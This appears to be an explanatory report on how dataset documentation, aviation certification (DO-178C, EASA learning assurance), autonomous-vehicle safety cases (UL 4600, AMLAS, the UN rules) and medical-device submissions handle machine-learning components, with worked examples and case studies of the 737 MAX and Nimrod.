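| Data statement (2018) | The variety of language, and the demographics of the speakers |
| Dataset nutrition label (2018, revised 2020 and 2022) | Originally, statistics on single variables and combinations of them; later, who wrote the documentation and how well they knew the data |
| Accountability documentation (Google, 2020) | Separate documents for the stages of making a dataset, with the cost of collection |
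| Healthsheet (Google, 2022) | The number of subjects, the criteria for including them, and the countries they came from |
| Data Card (Google, 2022) | Detailed statistics for every field, the handling of outliers, and the checks that the makers ran |

The statistics in a dataset nutrition label can reveal faults that don't appear in a written description. Suppose half of the lung scans in a dataset show tumours and half come from scanner A. Both figures look harmless, but a table combining them might show that 95% of the tumour scans came from scanner A. A model trained on these scans could then score well by learning to recognise the scanner.

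Heinke and colleagues broke the five formats they compared into 138 distinct pieces of information and found that 76 of these occur in only one format. They also broke the STANDING Together documentation recommendations into 51 pieces, of which the Healthsheet covers 29 and the Data Card template covers 16. Thirteen appear in none of the five formats, including the potential for labelling to introduce bias, so a developer could complete any of the formats without discussing whether cost was a fair proxy for need. Deciding which questions cover the same information takes judgement, so the counts are somewhat uncertain.

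Few people use any of these formats for health data. Heinke and colleagues searched GitHub and the articles that cite each format, and found about 260 completed documents, of which 176 were datasheets and only 18 described health datasets. They may have missed documents that companies keep in-house. Use is probably low partly because the documents take so much work to complete. The same team's Healthsheet for a diabetes dataset took more than 15 people over two months.

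Machine-readable formats could save some of that work. Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset's files, fields and splits in a form that software can load. If a Croissant file recorded the patient number and split for every image in the lung dataset, a short program could list the patients who appear in more than one split. But it could not decide whether cost is an acceptable substitute for need. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want the questions to make people think about what they are doing. It seems sensible to let software fill in counts, dates and file names, and to have the people who made the choices explain them.

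### Where datasheets fall short

Researchers have tested whether engineers notice more problems when they have a datasheet, but a datasheet can only help with information that someone recorded. Gebru and colleagues wrote example datasheets for two well-known datasets, chosen partly because the creators had documented them unusually well. They still had to answer "unknown" to some questions about one of them, a collection of film reviews.

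When a dataset has missing values, a team might fill each gap with the most common value in the column. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording why the team chose that value, why it did not delete the incomplete records, and what the filled cells now mean. Without this record, the next user has to reconstruct the decision from the data's processing history. The same work proposes barring any training dataset without a datasheet from a company's registry. This rule is reasonable for safety-critical products, but someone would have to read the datasheets, or teams would soon submit empty ones.

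Makers also withhold facts they have. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet may reveal proprietary information or expose a company to legal risk. Alderman and colleagues suggest that companies unable to share a dataset should at least summarize it. They recommend giving totals instead of individual entries for details that could endanger people, such as sexual orientation in countries that punish it. An auditor with only the totals can see that a group is small but can't calculate the model's error rate for that group.

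Makers of datasets scraped from websites often cannot ask people for consent or demographic details, and they may not know all the sources. The draft template by Amironesei and Dunietz at NIST allows them to describe the general kinds of source and how a source came to be included, for example through a web crawl. This is reasonable, but an auditor can't use such a description to check whether a particular test image was in the training data.

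Datasets can also change after their datasheets are written. Gebru and colleagues recommend an updated datasheet for each new version, and concede that constantly changing data needs different questions, such as how many instances there are per second. A dataset made of web links can change even if its makers do nothing, because the linked pages can disappear. NIST's default template requires a version number for every sheet and for any dataset that outsiders can access. Makers can add a signed list of file hashes, which are short codes computed from the files' contents. An auditor can recompute the codes to confirm that the files are the ones the sheet describes.

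### Standards in progress

In March 2025, NIST announced its project to draft standards for AI documentation. In September it published an outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), and asked for advice on which parts of the templates to require, recommend or suggest. The first full draft, by Amironesei and Dunietz, came out in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September.

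The draft is voluntary, unlike the data-governance duty in the EU AI Act. Its basic dataset template has seven main fields, and only the one that identifies the dataset is compulsory. The default version for general use also requires information on what the dataset contains, how the makers built it and, if it has a defined task, how they checked its suitability. But the number of instances and the splits are optional, so a sheet for the lung scans could conform to the draft and leave out the facts that expose the leak.

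The draft lets anyone fix this by writing a "profile", a version of the template for a particular field that can make optional entries compulsory. A profile for medical imaging could require the number of patients, the number of images per patient and how they were split.

NIST plans to revise the draft and submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). INCITS/AI would have to propose it as a new project, and SC 42 accept it, before the usual international negotiations could begin. SC 42 already has a series on data quality for machine learning, ISO/IEC 5259, whose first four parts appeared in 2024 and fifth in 2025. That series covers measuring and managing data quality, while NIST's draft specifies what a public description of a dataset should contain.

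## Aviation: tracing requirements to test results

NIST's draft leaves most datasheet entries to the developer's judgement. Makers of airborne software have much less choice, because an aircraft can't carry passengers until an aviation authority has accepted the evidence for its software. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the US and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. Both accept the same software standard, DO-178C, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The US body RTCA published DO-178C in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues the same text as ED-12C.

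### Levels, plans and traces

Engineers start with a safety assessment of the aircraft, in which they ask what would happen if a function failed. The worst credible outcome determines the software's level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement and decision, with proof that each condition can change its decision |
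| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every statement, and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major: a heavier workload for the crew, possibly injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: a slight nuisance | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

DO-178C assigns no failure rate to these levels. Guidance for large airliners sets the acceptable rate of a catastrophic failure at about one per billion flight hours, and by the 3/*n* rule a tester would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate.

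The developer first writes five plans, covering certification, development, verification, configuration management (version control) and quality assurance. The project then produces requirements, designs, code, test cases, results, problem reports and review minutes. The developer need send the authority only three documents: the certification plan, an index of the exact version of every item, and a closing summary that lists departures from the plan and known faults. The rest stays with the developer, where reviewers can inspect it.

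Trace records link requirements to test results, for example in a hypothetical landing aid that shows a pilot how far the aircraft is above or below the correct approach path.

| Link | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Show the vertical deviation from a 3° approach path |
| High-level software requirement | Calculate the deviation in degrees from height and distance, ten times a second |
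| Low-level requirement | Deviation = arctan(height ÷ distance) − 3° |
| Source code | A function a few lines long |
| Test case | Height 85 m, distance 1,852 m, expected answer −0.37° |
| Test result | Pass or fail, with the software version and the date |

Going down the trace, a reviewer confirms that every requirement has code and a test. Going up, the reviewer looks for code that no requirement calls for, such as a leftover routine from an older product that switches to a 4° path at certain airports. The coverage figures in the first table serve the same purpose. If the tests written from the requirements never run some part of the code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. (At Level D the developer can skip the low-level requirements and the trace to source code.)

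### What the authority samples

The FAA's job aid *Conducting Software Reviews Prior to Certification* (2004) divides the agency's involvement into four reviews. The first covers the plans, the second the requirements, design and code, the third the tests, and the fourth the finished package. In the second and third reviews, reviewers trace a sample of requirements to code and test results, then trace a sample of code back to the requirements. They also check a selection of problem reports and change records to see whether the team followed its plans. The FAA delegates much of this work to approved individuals, many of them employees of the manufacturer.

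Reviewers who sample trace links are likely to catch errors caused by habitual carelessness but likely to miss isolated ones. If 2% of a project's links are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If only one link in 2,000 is wrong, the chance is 2.5%.

### Where a learned model breaks the chain

Now suppose the landing aid has to work from a camera alone. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in each image, and ordinary code uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and deviation. The arctangent still has its trace. The network's trace fails in several places:

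1. A developer can write the high-level requirement, for example "mark each corner to within two pixels". Nobody can write the low-level one, because nobody knows a rule that separates runways from roads by the values of pixels. The developer supplies labelled images instead.
2. Training turns those images into perhaps millions of numbers, the weights, all of which can affect every answer. A reviewer can't point to the weights that implement "ignore roads". Slides from the joint committee that is writing a new standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the gap in these terms: the machine develops the low-level design, and people can't trace it directly to what the function is for.
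3. Tracing upwards no longer exposes unwanted behaviour. If nearly all the training runways had fresh white markings, the network may have learned to find paint. That habit has no lines of its own for a reviewer to question.
4. Coverage stops meaning anything. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, one test case can achieve 100%.
5. Testers of the arctangent can check a few values and trust the ones in between, because they can read the formula. A network may handle one image correctly and fail on the next, which differs only by a shadow.
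6. The network trains on powerful computers and then runs on a small avionics processor, where rounding and compression can change its answers.

The software that multiplies a neural network's weights can satisfy DO-178C and have no faults even when the network mistakes a road for a runway. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

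### Evidence about data and learning

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). These levels describe autonomy and are separate from the software levels A to E. The paper's main idea is "learning assurance", which is planned work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. Instead of a trace from requirement to code, it has the developer document four things.

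The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the model has to work. The developer lists its parameters, including altitude, weather, and camera properties such as blur and contrast, gives each a range, and records where one range depends on another. Specialists then review the list for gaps.

The data requirements follow from the domain and cover origin, accuracy, labelling, completeness, representativeness, and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. Developers must be able to trace each dataset back to its source and reproduce every operation performed on it. For safety-related uses, EASA explains independence as meaning that the test set should share no data point with the other two, which is a surprisingly weak condition. It would be met even if two frames from the same landing, taken a tenth of a second apart, were split between the training and test sets.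 The lung scan datasets that had the same patients in both training and test sets would also meet it.

A third set of records covers the learning process: the model's architecture, the training algorithm, settings, starting values, hardware and software, and the results. EASA does not accept models that keep learning in service, so these records can describe a fixed model.

The last item is evidence of generalisation, meaning performance on inputs the model has never met. EASA wants "quantifiable generalisation bounds". If *G* is the gap between the model's error rate in training and its error rate in operation, a bound is a statement that *G* will be smaller than some tolerance ε with a probability above 1 − δ. One classical version is

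*G* < √( (*d* · ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N* )

where *N* is the number of training examples and *d*, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of models is. For *d* = 1 million, 1 million images and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 0.83. The developer could then promise only that the error rate in flight will be within 83 percentage points of the one in training, which is useless. Getting the gap down to 5 points would take about 3.5 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and points to bounds from testing instead, which don't depend on the model's complexity.

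With 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured rate, with 95% confidence. But if the images are frames from only 50 landings, they are far from independent. Counting each landing as a single pass or fail widens the margin to about 19 points. Both calculations assume that future flights resemble the test flights, which is why the record of the operating domain matters.

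The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324, treats the model and the data processing around it as one unit, a "machine learning constituent", with its own requirements, data management, training and verification. Engineers then implement the constituent in ordinary software or hardware under the existing standards, and must show that it still performs as it did after training. The development process is W-shaped because it adds a second V of design and verification to the traditional one. *CoDANN II* (2021), a report by EASA and Daedalean, a maker of vision systems for aircraft, describes the same W-shaped process.

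The FAA considers the draft too concerned with the development process and too little with the model that ends up on the aircraft, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace. It wants applicants to set requirements, and show that the deployed system meets them, for six properties: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small changes in input, and completeness of the data. The FAA has a point, since a model can be bad even when its training is well documented. Still, an examiner would need the developer's records to judge whether the data was complete.

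### A runway detector, link by link

EASA's paper applies its objectives to a real prototype, Daedalean's visual landing system. The system guides small aircraft to hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility, using a nose camera and a neural network that works on 512 by 512 pixel images. The project did not capture the complete set of requirements that a real certification would, so the figures in the first two rows below are invented. The other rows mostly follow the prototype.

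| Link | Record | What a reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | From 3 km to 500 m out, show vertical deviation to within 0.2° | Compare it with the safety assessment |
| Model requirement | Mark each runway corner to within two pixels | Check the analysis of how corner errors affect the calculated position |
| Operating domain | Altitude, approach angle, sideways deviation, distance, time of day, weather, brightness, contrast | Look for conditions that pilots will meet and the list omits |
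| Data | Images from the same kind of camera as in service, with four marked corners | Count images for each combination of conditions, and re-mark a sample |
| Split | Test runways that the model has not trained on; separate teams for the training and test sets | Compare the two lists of runways |
| Learning record | Architecture, settings, training curves, final scores | Match the recorded model to the one in the test report |
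| Test | Results on familiar and unfamiliar runways, checked against GPS and radio landing guidance where available | Recount the errors and group them by condition |
| Installed model | Results on the avionics hardware | Run the same images and compare the answers |

Daedalean's data split is stricter than EASA's general wording. It takes account of runways and landings, and the developers couldn't open the test set while building the model.

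One way EASA suggests checking completeness is to divide the operating domain into boxes and count the data points in each. Suppose the developer uses five bands of distance, four of time of day, three of weather and three of sideways deviation. That makes 180 boxes, so 90,000 images would give an average of 500 per box. Adding five bands each for brightness and contrast makes 4,500 boxes with an average of 20 images, and many will be empty. An auditor who finds a cluster of failures in low sun can look up the matching boxes. If they hold only six images, the auditor has traced the failures to a probable cause, and the developer must either collect more data or exclude low sun from the approved conditions.

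This trace is useful but looser than the one DO-178C provides. The boxes cover only the conditions that somebody listed, and EASA concedes that nobody can codify every background that might appear in an image. A network that relies on white paint to identify runways could pass every check in the table if all the test runways had white paint. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that regulators have not yet given guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives, so two developers might justify their completeness claims quite differently.

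EASA assumes that the landing system in its worked example could contribute to failures up to "hazardous", which normally means Level B. Yet Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the agency as saying that it will initially accept machine learning only in items below Levels A and B. The example therefore seems too critical for approval, unless the design of the wider system justified a lower level.

### The rules in late 2026

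None of this is yet a binding rule. The 2024 concept paper is guidance, which EASA can apply to individual projects through special conditions. EASA published a proposed third issue of the paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and "advanced automation", in which a person may be absent.

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025, partly to apply the EU AI Act's requirements to aviation. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

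The joint standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025 its committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and its supporting papers, including the worked use cases, are due in mid-2027. The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before installation, up to Level C, and will leave out security and human factors.

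The FAA has handled AI systems case by case. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* appears to be still in its first version, from 2024. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) described it as a 31-page "living document" with no milestone dates. The agency has agreed with Collins Aerospace on a method of compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes. Collins supplied a description of the network and its operating domain, an account of the data and training, and test results. The function is Level D, and the pilot can ignore its suggestions. It was a sensible place to start because DO-178C does not require a trace to source code or structural coverage at that level.

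### The 737 MAX: a safety assessment out of date

Every scheme described so far depends on the safety assessment, which determines how much evidence the developer must produce. In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, which did not involve AI, the assessment did not keep up with changes to the design. A flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, whenever a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False readings from one sensor triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

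Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. It later extended the function to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to the House transportation committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020). MCAS could also activate again after the pilot had corrected it. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the simulator tests behind this rating had not reproduced a false sensor reading, which would have set off several alerts at the same time.

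The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine aviation authorities from outside the US, found that Boeing had not updated the certification documents to reflect the changes to MCAS and had not consistently updated the hazard assessment. No document submitted to the FAA evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Separate groups had received fragments of information about it, which made its importance hard to recognise. The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about MCAS's increased authority, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much work to delegate to Boeing said they did not. Boeing maintained that the FAA had considered the final configuration of MCAS before certifying the aircraft.

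Tracing the software from its requirements to its tests would probably not have exposed the problem, because a requirement for 2.5 degrees, code that commands 2.5 degrees and a test that confirms it are all consistent. The gap was earlier, between the changed requirement and the hazard assessment, and a reviewer could have found it only by comparing documents that had gone to different people.

EASA's machine-learning guidance has objectives that cover new requirements arising from data management or training. The developer must show that each one went back to the safety assessment and that someone worked out its effect. For the runway detector, a decision to permit landings at dusk would create such a requirement. The developer could collect dusk images, retrain the network and pass every test while the safety assessment still described a system used only in daylight.

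## Road vehicles: the safety case

Aviation standards give developers a list of objectives to meet. Regulators of driverless cars increasingly ask developers to make and defend their own argument that the car is safe, called a safety case. Under UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, this argument has to hold "for a given application in a given environment". In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) start from the standard's definition to explain the method used by their employer, the driverless taxi company Waymo.

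"Safe" here means free of unreasonable risk, not of all risk. ISO 26262, a car industry standard, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition sets no specific level of risk, so the developer has to choose an acceptance criterion, the level of risk that counts as reasonable, and a validation target, the figure that test results must reach to show that the car meets the criterion.

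### A small case about roadworks

A safety case has a top claim, sub-claims that should together make it true, evidence for each sub-claim, and assumptions. The argument is the reasoning that connects them. Some developers draw the case as a tree, while Waymo sets out its claims in tables. For a hypothetical driverless taxi, the part about roadworks might read as follows.

- Top claim: the taxi drives through roadworks on city streets, at up to 50 km/h, without unreasonable risk. The criterion is that it enters a closed lane no more than once in 10,000 passes.
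- Sub-claim 1: the taxi detects a closed lane from at least 45 metres away. Evidence: it did so in 2,997 of 3,000 recordings of roadworks.
- Sub-claim 2: after detecting the closure, it follows the temporary lane and keeps clear of workers. Evidence: 600 passes on public roads without an error.
- Sub-claim 3: if the software's confidence in its route falls too low, the taxi stops and contacts a remote assistant. Evidence: it failed to stop in 1 of 100 track tests.
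- Assumption: road crews put out cones and signs as the highway authority's manual requires.

An auditor might begin by checking how the team found the 3,000 recordings. If the team searched the taxis' logs for roadworks, the collection leaves out every site that a taxi drove through without detecting the roadworks. Those sites matter most, and the 99.9% detection rate does not count them.

The 45 metres also has to be checked against the taxi's stopping distance. At 50 km/h, a taxi that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 39 metres to stop. On a slippery road that allows only 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 55. Sub-claim 1 could therefore be true and still not support the top claim, because the case depends on an unstated assumption of good grip.

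The 600 passes are too few to support an error rate of one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 passes without an error. By the 3/*n* rule, 600 passes exclude only error rates above about one in 200.

The worst flaw is that the argument multiplies two failure rates, which is valid only if the failures are unrelated. The developer reasons that the taxi misses one closure in 1,000 and fails to stop once in 100, so it should enter a closed lane only once in 100,000 passes, ten times less often than the criterion allows. But software that has not detected the cones may assign full confidence to its route, so nothing would trigger a stop. Nearly every missed closure would then put the taxi in a closed lane, about once in 1,000 passes, ten times more often than the criterion allows.

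The auditor could test the assumption by visiting twenty sites and counting the missing or fallen cones. The auditor should also look for sub-claims that the case omits, such as one about a police officer waving traffic past the signs.

### The standards behind the case

Four documents cover different parts of the work.

| Document | Subject | Example at the roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems | The camera loses power just before the cones |
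| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault, from the limits of a design or from foreseeable misuse | The camera works, but low sun hides the cones |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, including their data and training | The training images include no roadworks at night |
| UL 4600 | The safety case itself | Nobody considered the police officer |

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) says that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for fully self-driving cars, and recommends adding UL 4600 and ISO 5083, a more recent document on automated driving. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a "publicly available specification", which requires less agreement than a full ISO standard.

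UL 4600 consists largely of long lists of topics that a safety case must address or give a reason for leaving out. It can cover very different vehicles because it sets no pass mark for how safely a car must drive, but a developer can therefore follow it and still choose a weak acceptance criterion.

### AMLAS: the machine-learning part

The detector in sub-claim 1 is a neural network, and Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method in 2021 for arguing that such a component is safe. They called it AMLAS, for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, each with a ready-made pattern of claims that the developer fills in and supports with records:

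1. Scoping sets out what the network does in the vehicle and which of the vehicle's safety requirements depend on it.
2. The developer turns those requirements into ones that a network can meet measurably, such as finding a cone at 45 metres in a stated range of light and weather.
3. Data management produces separate datasets for development, internal testing and final verification, with reasons for thinking that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
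4. The learning stage produces the model, together with a log of the choices behind it.
5. Verification tests the model on the third dataset, which its developers must not have seen.
6. Deployment puts the model into the vehicle and tests it there, with plans for handling its wrong answers.

Many of these records resemble the ones EASA wants for a runway detector. AMLAS adds an explicit argument at each stage for why the records are good enough, and an auditor can dispute that argument. At the second stage, for instance, an auditor could object that a network might meet its requirement by finding every standard cone, although many crews close lanes with barrels. The patterns don't specify how much evidence is enough, and AMLAS covers only the learned component, so it would not cover the mistaken multiplication in the taxi's safety case.

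### What the law requires

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards approved rules for automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes two parallel versions of the rules. UN Regulation No. 185 is the binding version, for places such as the EU and Japan where regulators must approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for countries including the United States, Canada and China, each of which decides whether to turn it into national law.

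The binding version is not yet in force. A United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives the agreement's 62 parties six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, object. That seems unlikely, since more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A UN official told the reporters to expect the rules in January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the wait at roughly one month, which doesn't match the notice.

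Under the rules, authorities examine both the company and the product. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards from design to retirement. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft called for periodic independent audits of this system, both internal and external. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case for the product. The approval authority reviews it, or a designated assessor may in countries that adopt the template, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley adds that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests if the evidence doesn't convince them.

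The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", but the rules don't quantify it. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). Assessors will still run some of their own tests, and under a European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they could consider the safety case's claims when choosing scenarios. For example, an assessor who had read the taxi's safety case could ask for a test with a lane closure at night and three cones missing.

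Much is still left to the assessor's judgement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains proposed wording for the official guidance under which authorities would assess each case on its own merits and no worked example would be compulsory. Approval in one participating country is valid in the others, so a developer with a weak case has an incentive to apply to the least demanding authority. According to papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UK pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in the regulation have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa.

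The same list includes a more technical problem, raised by Japan. Some new systems use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera image to steering. Their developers can't easily show why the system made a decision or find the cause of a crash. If the taxi used such a model, its safety case would have to change, because there may be no separate detector to test for sub-claim 1.

The EU already approves fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which also requires documentation and a safety management system. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for authorising vehicles, licensing operators and supervising vehicles in use. The Act also makes it a crime for an authorised company to withhold safety information from the regulator or provide false information, which gives managers a personal interest in accuracy. But the detailed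 rules were not yet in place in July 2026, when Gardner advised manufacturers in *UN automated driving regulation* (2026) to prepare robust safety cases.

No US federal rule requires a safety case. Manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into its regulations. The road safety agency NHTSA asked for comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) and is now updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and work zones among the possible chapters. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, wants regulators to go further. Its *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) includes a check on whether a developer's safety case has passed an audit by "competent and qualified independent auditors".

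### An outside audit of Waymo's programme

In November 2025, Waymo announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme (Waymo, 2025). The auditors reviewed the company's policies for writing claims, finding evidence and managing the whole process, and interviewed staff to check that people followed them. They assessed the programme against ISO 15026-2, an international standard that covers safety cases, and a best practice on assessing safety cases from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC). Waymo reported that the programme satisfied both.

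In a separate audit, TÜV SÜD spent several days observing the staff who give Waymo's cars information in confusing situations, and found that their work followed another AVSC best practice. A year earlier, Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD had also reviewed its work with emergency services.

The AVSC criterion was new, and Waymo belongs to the consortium that wrote it, along with General Motors, Volkswagen and Zoox (Blanco, 2025). SAE International published the *AVSC Best Practice for Assessment of Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* on 14 October 2025, only weeks before Waymo announced the result of an audit that had taken several months. The companies' involvement is reasonable, because those with working fleets probably know most about how to assess a safety case. But an audit against a standard that the industry wrote can't show that the standard is demanding enough.

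The audit's scope matters more because TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo manages its safety case, and the announcement doesn't say that the auditors tested whether individual claims were true. The maker of the hypothetical taxi could follow its approval policy for every claim and still approve the faulty multiplication. The announcement also doesn't include any claims from the case, list the evidence sampled or describe any weaknesses the auditors found.

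Waymo has published much about its method. Favarò and colleagues divide hazards into those arising from the system's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. They check the argument from the top down and the evidence from the bottom up, then check that staff have carried out what the case describes. The case covers the whole taxi service, including dispatch and remote assistance. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) introduces the twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before a release. Schnelle, Favarò and colleagues explain in *Assessing a Safety Case* how to judge whether the evidence supports each claim. But Favarò and colleagues call their publication "a methods paper, not a results paper", and outsiders still can't trace a particular claim to its evidence.

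### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air pipe in a compartment next to a fuel tank. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people who produced it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for more than thirty years, and they treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. BAE told its customer the task was complete even though it had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The case listed a hazard in the compartment where the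 fire probably began, but rated it improbable. The inquiry concluded that a careful job would have exposed the danger, and that the safety case had been the best chance of preventing the accident.

Haddon-Cave thought many military safety cases had similar faults. They were too long, outside contractors wrote them with little help from the people who flew and repaired the aircraft, and nobody kept them up to date. The inquiry also criticised auditors for checking the process of producing a case instead of its substance, and auditing only a company's safety case programme carries the same risk. The inquiry recommended keeping safety cases but making them short, readable and written in-house. It also suggested calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger.

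Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the investigation of the Therac-25 accidents, raises a more basic objection, that someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and hope that publishing their method will reduce it. Publishing a method in advance makes it harder to change the rules after seeing the results, but readers still can't tell whether the company left out an unfavourable test.

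### Independent challenge, recorded doubts and indicators

One remedy is to have someone outside the project challenge the safety case. Philip Koopman, the primary author of UL 4600 according to his *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), wants an external body to accredit the assessors' independence. In *Independence and Safety*, he also asks whether the assessors put their opinion in writing and whether a negative opinion stops a release. But independence alone is not enough. In the Nimrod case, the Ministry of Defence's independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved BAE's work without reading its reports. An audit report should therefore list the claims that the auditors tried to disprove and describe how they tried.

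Developers can also record in the case itself any reason a claim might be false, which safety engineers call a "defeater". In the taxi's case, sub-claim 3 could have the defeater "the software may be confident when it has missed the cones". The entry would name the person responsible and the test that would settle the matter, such as driving past lane closures that the detector is known to miss. An auditor who found no defeaters in a large case would have good reason to distrust it. But recording doubts achieves little if managers can ignore them. BAE's hazard log contained the open items, and the project still went ahead. A sensible rule would block a claim with an open doubt until somebody resolves the doubt or a named manager accepts the risk in writing.

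Once the taxis are in service, the developer can test the claims against what happens on the road. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, measurements with a threshold, each tied to a claim. Suppose the fleet makes 1,000 passes through roadworks a day. If the top claim is true, taxis should enter closed lanes no more than about three times in 30 days on average. At that rate, the chance of nine or more entries is about 0.4%, so if nine occur, the developer should treat the claim as false and restrict the taxis until it finds the cause. The UN rules would give authorities some of the data for such checks. According to Sandhu and colleagues, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, send follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and submit performance data every year.

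Some indicators can give a warning before a crash. The European Commission tested two on driving records that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would pick out the crash about 88% of the time, and the time left before a collision would do so about 83% of the time. Neither would register a taxi that drove into an empty closed lane, so the roadworks claim needs its own indicator.

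That indicator needs a source besides the taxi's own log, such as reports from road crews or people reviewing a random sample of video. If the detector misses the cones, the log will show an ordinary drive along an open lane.

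## Medical devices: what regulators ask manufacturers to document

Makers of AI medical devices in the United States send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a marketing submission, which is a file of records in standard sections. Unlike Waymo, they don't normally write one long argument for safety. On the usual route, called 510(k), the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. A De Novo request covers a new type of device that has low or moderate risk and no predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the company to show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

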